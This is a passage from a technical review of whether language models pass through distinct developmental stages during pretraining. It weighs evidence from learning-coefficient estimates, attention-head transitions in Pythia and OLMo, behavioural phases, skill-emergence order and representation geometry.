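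Finally, Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of each component at the last checkpoint with a Metropolis sampler, which rejects some of its proposed moves to avoid the bias from the step size. The estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as their causal effects, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The team had not identified a circuit for natural text, where brackets may well involve different components. Even so, the drop is a reason not to assume that a geometric measure validated on an artificial task will work on ordinary text.

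### Which evidence should count for more

The compressibility results are the best reason to think that whole-model LLC estimates track something real over long stretches of training. Identifying stages also depends on timing, however, and Ji and colleagues come much closer to testing that. Their results are discouraging for plain SGLD and mixed for measurements that stay close to the checkpoint. But they cover only one model and one task, and the whole-model estimates used a better sampler and much stronger localization, so the same failures may not fully apply to them.

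The two studies also use neighbourhoods of different sizes. Ji and colleagues allowed the predictions to change by at most 0.02 nats, the unit of the loss used here, while the compression test allowed the loss to rise by 0.5, which means the model typically gives the correct token about 61% of its original probability. The agreement between SGLD and compression may therefore show that both measure how well a model withstands fairly large disturbances, whereas the theory that links plateaus to stages concerns the limit of very small ones.

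### What a full series would cost

Neither Urdshals and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues use the LLC to divide the training of a model above a billion parameters into stages. The cost of the basic estimates can't be the main obstacle. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU for each LLC estimate for the 6.9B model, so all 154 public checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours, or about $1,600 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

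A careful series, with five temperatures and chains ten times as long, would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, or $81,000. Training such a model on 300 billion tokens takes roughly 8,600 GPU-hours, assuming six operations per parameter per token and 400 trillion operations per second. The basic series would therefore cost about 6% as much as the training run, and the careful one about three times as much.

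For the early stages, the scarcity of public checkpoints is a bigger obstacle than the compute required. Pythia's only checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000 is at step 1,000, so even accurate estimates couldn't locate a plateau there. It would make more sense to train a new 1B model at a constant learning rate and save 500 checkpoints, most of them early. If the compute per estimate grows in proportion to model size, a basic series of estimates for this model would take about 250 GPU-hours. Researchers could then repeat the estimates at other temperatures only around the apparent plateaus, and check whether the model's predictions and attention heads change at the same points.

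## Transitions in single heads and layers versus the whole network

An LLC curve for the whole model doesn't show when each component changes. To tell whether transitions in individual components form a whole-network stage, we need to compare the time between transitions with how long each one lasts.

### Measuring the spread of onsets

Call the point at which a component's transition is 10% complete its onset. A simple measure of synchrony is then

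spread ratio = log(latest onset / earliest onset) / log(growth in tokens during one transition)

Suppose a network has four heads, and each needs 1.5 times as many tokens to get from 10% to 90% complete:

| Onsets (billion tokens) | Spread ratio | Growth in tokens while the average of the four heads goes from 10% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 0.65 | 1.6-fold |
| 1, 4, 16, 64 | 10.3 | 69-fold |
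| 1, 1.1, 58, 64 | 10.3 | 76-fold |

The heads change equally abruptly in all three networks. They share a boundary in the first network but change one by one in the second. The third network has the same ratio as the second but two clear boundaries, because the ratio within each pair of heads is only about 0.24. A high ratio therefore doesn't rule out stages, and researchers should also calculate the ratio within each cluster of onsets.

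The measure requires checkpoints spaced more closely than the onsets. It also works better when each component's onset is defined relative to that component's final level, because a fixed threshold makes weak components appear to start late.

### Sixteen heads in the small model

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) went back to the 3-million-parameter model with five stages and estimated a separate LLC for each of its 16 heads. For each head, they sampled only that head's weights and held all others fixed. They could also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as code, to see how much a head's weights matter for it.

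The heads' curves start out similar and then diverge. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a clustering algorithm, the groups matched what the heads do. The groups were previous-token heads, induction heads, a head that attends to the current token, and heads that memorise common phrases, including phrases with gaps such as "prevent … from". In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule ended with a lower LLC than heads that had memorised many phrases. The team chose the number of groups by eye, and each layer has only eight heads, but the groups carried over fairly well to runs with other seeds.

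The two induction heads form at different times. When the LLC is measured on code, it peaks several thousand steps earlier for one head than for the other, and removing either head while tracking in-context learning confirms the delay. Stage 4, which is named after these heads, lasts only 8,500 steps, so it contains at least two transitions in individual heads.

Heads also keep changing in stage 5, where Hoogland and colleagues had identified nothing. The link between the current-token head and the phrase heads in the second layer strengthens sharply towards the end of stage 4 and weakens just as sharply early in stage 5. Some predictions also move between layers. At step 8,500, a first-layer head predicts "ago" in phrases like "years ago", but by the end of training a second-layer head does this. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first-layer heads stop predicting some simple phrases as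 they begin to support more complex predictions in the second layer, such as closing nested brackets.

The results also weaken the evidence for the boundaries at the start and end of stage 3, which had looked secure because the whole-model LLC starts falling at the first and rising at the second. Wang and colleagues trained the model with three more seeds, and in some runs this LLC never fell, although Hoogland and colleagues had found the first four stages with all five of their seeds. The LLCs of the phrase heads, however, began to fall after stage 2 in every run. In these runs, the change in one group of heads is more reproducible than the boundary in the whole-model curve, probably because increases elsewhere in the model can cancel it out in the total.

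When the team measured the whole-model LLC on other kinds of text, most curves kept roughly the same shape. But the fall in stage 3 flattened on children's stories and on text in other languages, and it began about 1,000 steps earlier on scientific abstracts. The team suspects a small change in the sampling temperature caused this. If so, a modest change in settings can move this stage boundary or nearly erase it.

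They also made the previously missing comparison with the Hessian for this language model. The Hessian's trace showed the boundaries after stages 1 and 3 but did not separate stage 2 from stage 3.

### How heads respond to kinds of tokens

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same model with a measure called susceptibility. They randomly varied the weights near a checkpoint, as in LLC estimation. For each head and token, they then measured whether the variations in that head that raise the average loss raise the loss on that token more or less than on others. A negative susceptibility means they raise it more, so the head probably helps to predict the token. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head.

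Most of the variation between tokens comes from a single pattern in which all 16 heads respond alike. This pattern accounts for 99% of the variance at step 900 and 95% at the end of training. The differences between heads are in the small remainder. A measure dominated by the common pattern could easily make the network look synchronised, and the trend shared by Pythia-1B's components may have the same effect.

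The average susceptibilities for repeated text begin to change slowly at about step 2,000 and change quickly from shortly before step 10,000. Those for spaces and line breaks begin to shift at about step 1,000. By step 9,000, tokens that follow a run of spaces form a separate group, apparently because the model is learning to count spaces. This group rejoins the other tokens at one end by step 17,500 and at the other end later, during stage 5. Counting spaces and copying from context therefore develop over different but overlapping periods.

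Wang, Baker and colleagues show this mostly with two-dimensional maps of the tokens, which looked similar for all four seeds even though the heads responsible differed. They drew the maps at only four checkpoints, chosen because earlier work had placed the ends of stages there, so the maps aren't independent evidence for those boundaries. The small vocabulary also makes separate space tokens unusually common, and a larger model may have no similar structure.

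### When one structure opens the way for another

Local transitions can still produce something close to a stage if other abilities depend on them. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found an example in BERT, an older model with about 110 million parameters that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides.

BERT develops attention heads that link grammatically connected words, such as an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues measured this by picking the best head for each type of connection and counting how many words it linked correctly. In all three runs, the count jumped at the start of a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. While the loss was still dropping, the model's score on BLiMP, a test of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, began to climb. Warmup had ended at step 10,000, and the jumps remained when the team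 used continuous measures or plotted them against the size of the weights.

Both changes begin within a 1.5-fold increase in training, so at a coarser checkpoint spacing they would look like a single boundary. To find out whether one depends on the other, Chen and colleagues changed the training objective to

loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses the attention structure and a negative λ encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

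| Treatment of the attention structure | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With suppression throughout training, neither the attention structure nor the grammar score showed a clear jump. The loss dropped early, at about step 6,000, as the model learned another way to predict words. If the team lifted the suppression before this drop, the attention structure still formed, and it formed sooner. If they waited until after the drop, the attention structure never had its usual jump. The models did worst when the suppression ended in the middle of the drop.

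This experiment is much better evidence of dependence than two curves that rise together. It is imperfect because the penalty probably also restricts useful local attention, since grammatically linked words are often close together. The suppressed model also still scored well above the 50% expected by chance, so it learned a good deal of grammar by other means. But the experiment shows that a transition can be necessary for the usual course of development and still be avoidable. A sequence of stages might therefore describe one common route through training, while the same network could take others.

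### Induction heads and attention sinks at a billion parameters

Xu's study is the only one here that dates several kinds of head across whole models above a billion parameters. It compares Pythia 1B with two models from Ai2, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model, though the list for OLMoE has only eight.

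Besides induction heads, Xu looked for attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. A head's attention always adds up to 1, so even a head with nothing to contribute has to put it somewhere, and the first token seems to be a harmless place. Xu counts a head as a sink if the first token is its strongest target and gets at least 30 times as much attention as a typical position. The threshold for induction heads is 50 times.

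Xu dates each milestone by the first checkpoint that reaches it. The change could have come at any time since the previous sampled checkpoint, so it is safer to give intervals:

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 induction heads | 1.1–6.3 billion tokens | 10–23 billion | By 20 billion |
| 30 heads that attend to the current token | 1.1–6.3 billion | 23–52 billion | By 20 billion |
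| 30 previous-token heads | 1.1–6.3 billion | 52–117 billion | By 20 billion |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 1.1–6.3 billion | 117–264 billion | 20–41 billion |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 80–300 billion | 117–264 billion | 104–419 billion |

In OLMo, the first four milestones fall in four consecutive intervals, so these kinds of head develop at different times. In Pythia, all four fall in one interval, but the number of tokens grows almost sixfold within it, so the heads could seem to develop together only because of the choice of checkpoints.

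Two thirds of the final induction heads had passed the threshold within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Xu concludes that attention sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE, measured in tokens. This compares when three induction heads have appeared with when half of all heads are sinks. Given the intervals, the factor is between 5 and 26 in OLMo and at least 5 in OLMoE. By the same standard, it is at least 12 in Pythia, so sinks form much later there too.

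Half of all heads is a much higher threshold than three heads, though. In OLMoE, 9 of 256 heads (3.5%) were already sinks at the first checkpoint, more than the number of induction heads. It is therefore fairly certain that most sinks appear after the induction heads, but only OLMo provides evidence that the first ones do too. Even that evidence is inconsistent, because Xu's text places the first sink at 10 billion tokens, while the tables show none at 52 billion.

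### How sharp is the jump in OLMo?

According to Xu, attention sinks spread gradually in Pythia and OLMoE but in a sharp phase transition in OLMo, where the share of heads with sinks rose from 7.4% at 117 billion training tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion. With no measurement in between, the change could have taken a few billion tokens or the whole interval, over which the number of training tokens more than doubled.

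The data do put limits on the width of each transition. If the share of sinks rises steadily towards its final value, going from 10% to 90% of that value takes at most an 11.5-fold increase in tokens in OLMo, at least a 10-fold increase in OLMoE, and at least a 12-fold increase in Pythia. So OLMo's transition is almost certainly narrower than the other two, as Xu says, but it isn't necessarily sharp.

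The threshold could also exaggerate the jump. If the heads' attention ratios for the first token were spread evenly between 5 and 25 at one checkpoint and all quadrupled by the next, the share of heads above 30 would go from zero to 88%, even though every head had changed gradually.

Xu attributes the difference in shape between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, saying that both models were trained on a dataset called DCLM. But Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists OLMo's training data as Dolma, a different dataset. If Xu is right about OLMoE, the two models differ in both data and architecture, and comparing them can't separate the effects of data from those of architecture. The comparison between Pythia and OLMo still involves two datasets, but OLMo's is Dolma rather than DCLM.

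The learning-rate warmup probably did not cause the jump, which came between steps 56,000 and 126,000. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7-7B* describes a warmup of only 2,500 steps followed by a slow decay for a related 7B model, but the 1B model may have had a different schedule.

The best reason to take the jump in OLMo seriously is that it happened across many layers. At 117 billion tokens, all the sinks were in layers 3 to 5 (counting from 0). By 264 billion, eleven more layers that previously had no sinks had them in 6 to 16 of their 16 heads. This is the closest thing to a network-wide boundary in Xu's data, though it concerns only one kind of attention. Layers 0 and 1 had no sinks at any checkpoint of any model. In OLMoE, some middle layers had sinks at 20 billion tokens, but layer 2 had none until about 2.5 trillion, more than 100 times as many tokens.

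### Heads that change jobs

The spread of onsets is harder to interpret if heads later lose the role they acquired. Xu found an overlap of about a third between early and final induction heads in Pythia 1B, and a similar overlap recurs in OLMo and OLMoE. Heads that join late also lower this figure, so it does not mean that two thirds of the early heads disappeared. OLMo's final set has three heads, so an overlap of a third means that it began with one head, kept it, and later gained two. The figures for Pythia fit five early heads, three of which dropped out, plus one that joined later.

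In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads almost completely lost their preference for the token to copy. But removing one of them from the finished model lowered accuracy on a copying task by 3.1 percentage points, far more than removing random heads from the same layer. That head had switched to finding the earlier occurrence of the current token, which Xu regards as another part of the induction circuit. The early heads that turned into sinks, by contrast, no longer mattered for copying. This explanation rests on few cases, since only OLMoE had heads that moved to another part of the circuit.

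Even a single head may have more than one onset. In Pythia 1B, the outputs of the strongest induction head became much more varied between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, but the head didn't pass the induction threshold until between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. It had started to specialise at least twice as early as its attention pattern suggests, and possibly much earlier.

Xu, the study's only author, took the method from a companion paper, also by Xu, and had only one training run of each model. The broad order of events in OLMo is probably reliable, because the differences are large, but particular heads may well play different roles in another run.

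### What a stage named after one circuit means

We can tell when a circuit forms, but the rest of the model may not change at the same time. Defining stages by attention sinks instead of induction heads would divide OLMo 1B's training run at a different point.

Naming a stage after one circuit is easier to defend if much of the model's later development depends on that circuit. The BERT experiment suggests how to test this in a larger model. Researchers could suppress induction heads during training and see which other transitions don't happen, which happen late, and which happen as usual. If most happen as usual, the induction-head transition marks little more than a change in copying.

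### What would show synchrony in a large model

To show that a stage boundary spans the whole network, researchers need to know when the change begins in nearly all components, including the feed-forward blocks, which none of these head-by-head studies cover. Saving a checkpoint whenever the number of tokens has grown by 5% would take about 164 checkpoints between 0.1 and 300 billion tokens. Pythia has nearly as many, but they are mostly from late in training. With 5% spacing, a transition that takes a 1.5-fold increase in tokens would span about eight checkpoints.

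Researchers could then count how many components have their onset in each part of the run. If the onsets of 144 components, the number in Pythia-1B, were spread evenly on a log scale of training tokens, about seven would fall in any window in which the token count grows 1.5-fold. Finding 60 in one such window, and few on either side, would be good evidence of a shared boundary. Like any claimed boundary, the window should recur with other seeds and in other measures, even if different heads take on each role.

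An abrupt change in the pattern that all components share may itself be the stage boundary. Researchers should subtract a slow change in that pattern before comparing when the components' own transitions begin, because otherwise it will make unrelated components look synchronised.

OLMo 1B is an easy place to start testing whether the eleven layers acquired their sinks together or one after another. Xu calls the checkpoints before and after the jump "adjacent published checkpoints", but Ai2 announced one for every 1,000 steps in its model card. If Ai2 released them all, there are 69 between those two, which is enough to tell.

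## Phases in what large models predict

A large model's predictions could pass through a few clear phases even if its heads and layers change at different times, because each prediction combines the outputs of many components. Researchers can also study predictions without looking inside the network, which makes many models easier to compare.

### From word frequency to longer phrases

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints on the same English text. Most belong to Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The rest come from eight runs of GPT-2 and from 18 small models that the team trained on about 2 billion tokens each. Twelve of those 18 use the Mamba or RWKV architecture instead of the transformer.

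The test items are about 117,000 words, each in a sentence that appears in none of the models' training data. For each word, the team recorded the log-probability that a checkpoint gave it and compared this with three simple predictors:

- **Frequency** is how common the word is in the training text.
- **N-gram probability** is how often the word follows the n − 1 words before it. For "day" after "the end of the", the 5-gram estimate divides the count of "the end of the day" by the count of "the end of the". If the full phrase never occurs, the team takes the estimate from a context one word shorter and multiplies it by 0.4.
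- **Semantic similarity** is how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, according to a separate set of word vectors.

The correlation with word frequency peaked first, and the correlations with longer n-grams peaked later, in order of length. Each correlation fell after its peak, so the models moved away from the simpler statistics as they learned more complex ones, and larger models moved further away.

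Models probably learn in this order because every training token carries information about word frequency, while any given word pair appears much less often and a five-word phrase less often still. Predicting longer phrases also requires the model to combine several earlier tokens.

Since the three predictors overlap, Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

log-probability ≈ a × frequency + b × 5-gram probability + c × similarity

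Frequency and 5-gram probability are also logarithms here. In phase 1, a rises steeply from about zero and c rises with it, while b stays near zero or dips slightly below it. In phase 2, a falls and b rises. In phase 3, the coefficients begin to stabilise.

The regression explains up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, but only at the end of phase 1, when the predictions depend mostly on word frequency. After that, the fit gets worse, especially for the largest Pythia models, although it stays above 50%. The larger models also begin to outperform the smaller ones on benchmarks during phase 3, so the unexplained variance probably includes much of what makes them more capable. Phase 3 therefore covers everything after the last visible change, like the fifth stage of Hoogland and colleagues' small model.

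### Peaks without separate stages

The boundary between phases 1 and 2 is better defined than the boundary between phases 2 and 3, because the first is a peak in a and the second is only a slowdown. Even so, the peak's position is uncertain in Pythia, because the team used 20 checkpoints, most at about twice the step of the one before. If a is highest at one checkpoint, the true peak could lie anywhere in the fourfold range between its two neighbours.

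Successive peaks can also appear without separate stages. Suppose a model learns to use one-word, two-word and three-word statistics along three S-shaped curves. Each curve takes an 80-fold increase in tokens to go from 10% to 90%, and each comes at only 2.7 times as many tokens as the one before. Suppose also that each extra word of context adds an equal amount of independent information, and that the predictions start with a little random noise. The curves overlap so much that their sum rises smoothly, yet the correlation with word frequency peaks first, and the correlation with two-word statistics peaks at about three times as many tokens. The peaks that Michaelov and colleagues found are therefore good evidence that models learn these statistics in a particular order, but not that they learn them in distinct stages.

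The timing of the phases depends on more than model size. In Pythia, larger models generally go through the phases earlier, but in GPT-2 the larger of the two sizes goes through them later. The GPT-2 runs and the 18 small models also tend to take fewer steps than Pythia, even though each of their steps covers only a quarter as many tokens. Induction heads took more steps to form with smaller batches, so something else in the training setup, such as the data or the learning rate, probably matters here.

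The order is very consistent. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of the 18 small models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when one was a transformer and the other was not. This suggests that the text and the task of predicting it shape the early phases more than the architecture does. The study has only one run of each model above a billion parameters, all from Pythia, but these runs follow the same pattern as the smaller models, whose results barely differ between seeds.

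### Choosing between two countries

The n-gram phases describe predictions on ordinary text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* follows a single task for much longer, with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by comparing the two areas, by choosing the country it has read about more often, or by always choosing the country in a certain position in the question. Choosing the more familiar country gives the wrong answer here, because the training text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil.

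To tell these methods apart, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and recorded the model's choices. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the model's choice, right or wrong, from how often the model had seen each name so far, the true areas, and a constant that captures any preference for a position. They measured the importance of each by how much less accurately the regression predicts the model's choices without it.

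All four OLMo 2 models went from frequency to position, but only two went on to the correct method, the 13B at around 1 trillion tokens and the 32B at around 400 billion. The 32B model's last change was fairly gradual. In the team's list of accuracies, it averaged about 62% between 59 and 202 billion tokens and about 82% from 697 billion onwards, and going from 10% to 90% of that rise took roughly a 2.5-fold increase in tokens. The 13B model's accuracy is too noisy to date its transition. It was 68% at 17 billion tokens, 62% at 697 billion and 68% again at 999 billion.

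Accuracy can also give the wrong idea of how a model chooses its answers. The 7B model scored 68% after 17 billion tokens and 65% at the end of pretraining, although it never learned to compare areas. Larger countries tend to appear more often in the training text, so a model that chooses the more familiar name will often be right. A model that always chooses the country in the same position scores exactly 50%.

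Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. By that measure, the 13B and 32B models made their transitions after almost the same amount of compute (13 billion × 1 trillion and 32 billion × 400 billion are both about 1.3 × 10²²). But the 7B model had received about twice as much by the end of pretraining without making the transition, so compute alone can't explain when the transition happens.

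### How the data set the phases

The researchers also trained transformers with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with artificial sentences that state the correct comparison. With no such sentences, or with 0.01%, the models went from frequency to position and stayed there. With 0.1%, they went through all three phases. With 1%, they went straight from frequency to the correct method. They did about as well on pairs that the researchers had left out of the artificial sentences, so they hadn't just memorised the answers.

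In these runs the frequency phase peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000, shortly after learning-rate warmup ended at step 800. The learning rate can't be the main cause, though, because the phase became much weaker under the same schedule when the team selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often. This is good causal evidence that the number and strength of the phases depend on the data, at least in small models.

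The team then gave the 32B model nine kinds of comparison, including film release dates and university endowments, and asked for the larger value in one version of each and the smaller value in the other. At the first public checkpoint, frequency was the most important factor in 15 of the 18 versions, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller value. The more familiar name is usually wrong in those versions, so the early preference for it doesn't come from partial knowledge of the answers.

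The later phases came at different times for different comparisons, and some never came. At 1 trillion tokens, well after the model had begun to compare countries by area, it still chose whichever film came first in 42% of box-office pairs. At 5 trillion tokens, it still chose whichever university came first in 37% of pairs compared by student numbers. If the position phase ended because the whole network changed stage, it should end at about the same time for all these tasks, which are nearly identical in form.

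The labels make the changes look sharper than they are, because the team names each phase after its most important factor. If the importance of frequency falls slowly from 6 to 4 while that of position rises from 4 to 6, the label switches from frequency to position all at once, when position becomes the more important factor.

Public checkpoints also miss the beginning of this sequence. The first one for OLMo 2 1B is at step 1,000, so the researchers retrained the model from scratch to that step and tested it every 200 steps. Frequency was already the main factor in seven of the nine comparisons at step 200. The other two seemed to start with the correct method, but the 1B model is bad at both, so this is probably noise. For country areas, the importance of frequency was highest at step 400 and had begun to fall by step 1,000. The first public checkpoint of the 32B model comes after 9 billion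 tokens, by which time the model had probably formed its induction heads too. Repeating the first 1,000 steps of a 1B model takes only about ten GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations per second, so more researchers could fill this gap.

### The order in which skills appear

Even if each task has its own boundaries, models might still learn the tasks in the same order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests this with 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or naming a capital city, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then "RUNNING". For each model, the researchers dated a task by the first checkpoint at which the model answered more than 80% of the questions exactly right. They then ranked the tasks by date and compared the rankings of ten models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

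The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple cases of working out who a pronoun refers to came early in all of the models. Changing case came next, followed by changing word forms, translation, and a long tail of harder tasks.

In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. It emerged before only one component in 19 cases and before both in 3. All three involve finding a first letter. The component version of that task uses whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", so it may be harder than the composite task of taking the first letter of one translated word.

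The result for composite tasks is weaker than it looks. With checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, a composite task that reached the threshold before its components could still appear to tie with them, and ties count in favour of the expected order. The 80% threshold also makes that order more likely to appear. Suppose a model forms "running" correctly 88% of the time and capitalises correctly 88% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets the combination right 77% of the time. Both components have passed the threshold and the composite hasn't, even though the model may have nothing further to learn about combining them.

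The agreement between models also depends on using a fixed threshold. When the team dated each task by when a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. The researchers argue that relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model can reach half of a very poor score early. That objection is fair, but fixed thresholds mix timing with difficulty. Suppose two tasks improve along the same S-shaped curve, each taking a tenfold increase in tokens to go from 10% to 90% of its final score, but one ends at 100% and the other at 82%. With a fixed threshold of 80%, the second appears to emerge after 3.3 times as many tokens as the first, even though both improve at the same time.

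Tasks that neither of two models learns also raise the correlation between them, because those tasks tie for last place in both. If two models never learned the 12 composites that end with reversing a word, and each learned the other 79 tasks in a random order, the rank correlation would still be about 0.34. The reported correlations are well above that, so the shared order is real, but part of it may reflect the same tasks being hard for both models.

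A smaller study shows that the timing of these skills can vary considerably. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of text and followed 17 of the same tasks. A model first trained on formal proofs reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than one that started from random weights. In both models, scores on the BLiMP grammar test had mostly levelled off by 10 to 25 billion tokens, while scores on the 17 tasks kept rising until the end. Cheng and colleagues also describe three phases in their models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with the loss), with boundaries at 3 and 20 billion tokens. However, perplexity falls throughout, and they present no test for these boundaries.

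### What exact-match scoring does to a curve

Exact-match scores also affect how sudden a skill appears. For a ten-token answer, a rise in per-token accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the score from 3% to 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 to claims of emergent abilities in larger models, writing that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that they found most of the apparent jumps disappeared with smoother scores, such as the log-probability of the right answer or the number of edits needed to correct a wrong one.

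The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints, but there it can delay a skill's apparent emergence more than it sharpens it. Suppose the chance of getting each answer token right rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and going from 10% to 90% takes a tenfold increase in training tokens. The exact-match score for a ten-token answer covers the same range in a 5.3-fold increase, so it looks somewhat sharper, but it reaches its midpoint at four times as many training tokens as the per-token score. Two skills that develop together can therefore seem to emerge far apart because one has longer answers, which is another reason to be cautious about an order based on exact matches.

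A threshold makes a jump look most abrupt when all the questions are about equally hard. If their difficulty varies, a model starts passing them at different times and the average rises gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends scoring easy and hard questions separately, as well as trying different prompts and removing worked examples from them.

### Jumps that remain with smoother scores

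Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They scored intermediate checkpoints on two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and by the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. On both measures, as with accuracy, performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

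This is good evidence that thresholds in scoring don't explain every jump. But Du and colleagues plot performance against loss, and a bend that looks sharp on that axis can be gradual in training time. If the loss falls with an exponent of 0.05, within the range Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, lowering it from 2.2 to 2.1 takes 2.5 times as much training.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that performance on its own set of tests goes up and down during pretraining, which it calls mode-hopping. Performance on ten common datasets was stable. The swings remain under a continuous score, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, so they are probably not an effect of scoring. They don't look like developmental stages either, since a model should not keep crossing a stage boundary in both directions.

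Repeated runs provide another kind of evidence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that scores from different seeds can fall into two separate groups. When they do, a smooth average would hide a jump in individual runs. This is hard to check above a billion parameters, where most models have only one run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* found breaks in several continuous measures at the same point, but only in small models.

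The findings on large models differ in how well they withstand the objection:

| Finding | Score | With a continuous score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlations with longer n-grams peak later | Log-probability of each word | Holds, since the score is already continuous |
| Frequency, then position, then the correct comparison | Which of two names the model prefers | Order probably holds, but nobody has tested it |
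| Same order of skills across families | Exact match above 80% | Unknown |
| Exam scores improve below a certain loss | Probability of the correct answer, Brier score | Holds, though it may be gradual in tokens |
| Mode-hopping | Difference between two probabilities | Holds, but the changes reverse |

The entity comparison is less vulnerable than the skill order because each answer depends on a single choice between two names, whereas long answers can exaggerate a change. The researchers already extract the model's scores for both names, so they could track the gap between the scores instead of only recording which is higher.

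### Shared order and shared boundaries

A shared order of learning doesn't favour stages over continuous change. The quantization model also predicts a shared order, because models trained on similar text learn the skills most common in that text first. Rank correlations can't distinguish stages from continuous change because they discard timing. If one model learns 90 tasks at even intervals and another learns the same tasks in the same order but in three tight bunches, their rankings agree perfectly.

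The behavioural evidence is therefore much stronger for a broadly shared order of learning than for shared boundaries between stages. The best candidate for a shared boundary is the point, very early in training, when models stop relying mainly on word frequency. It appears in every architecture when measured with a continuous score on a broad sample of ordinary text. The later transitions that researchers have dated in large models are specific to particular tasks, and in OLMo 2 32B results on even closely related comparisons change at very different times.

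The skill study's researchers could use their existing data to test for later boundaries. They could rescore the same checkpoints using the log-probability of the right answer, find when each of the 91 tasks improves fastest, and count how many do so in each interval. If the tasks clustered more than we would expect if their timings were independent, and the clusters came at the same point relative to other changes in several model families, that would be evidence of a shared boundary. The test would require no new training, but because the checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, it could reveal only later boundaries.

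## Phases in the internal representations of large models

At each position in a text, a language model represents the text so far as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and calculates its next prediction from the final version of that vector. These internal representations can change a great deal during training while scores on a given test stay the same, so they might show boundaries between stages that behavioural tests miss.

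### Effective rank and spectral decay

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied how widely these vectors spread out. They fed each checkpoint 15,000 passages of web text, took the last layer's vector at the last token of each passage, and found the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. The variances along these directions, σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on from largest to smallest, form a spectrum. If p_i is direction i's share of the total variance, the effective rank, known as RankMe, is

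RankMe = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, RankMe is k. The second measure is α, the decay rate from fitting σ_i ∝ i^−α to the spectrum. A higher α means the variance falls off faster from one direction to the next.

For example, suppose the vectors vary along four directions, with a total variance of 4. If the variances are 1, 1, 1 and 1, α is 0 and RankMe is 4. If they are 2.81, 0.70, 0.31 and 0.18, α is 2 and RankMe is 2.4, because most of the variance lies along one direction.

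### Three phases in OLMo 2 and Pythia

Li and colleagues calculated both measures for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and for Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion. RankMe fell, rose and fell again during pretraining, while the loss fell almost steadily. They name three phases:

- In the short "warmup" phase, RankMe collapses while the learning rate is rising. At step 1,000, OLMo 2 7B still produces repetitive text that ignores the context.
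- In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the vectors spread into more directions and RankMe grows two- to threefold.
- In the "compression-seeking" phase, the variance concentrates in the leading directions and RankMe falls again.

These phases are marked on plots, and no token counts are stated for the boundaries. The first boundary comes near the end of the learning-rate warmup (about 3 billion tokens in Pythia), so it may simply be an effect of the learning-rate schedule.

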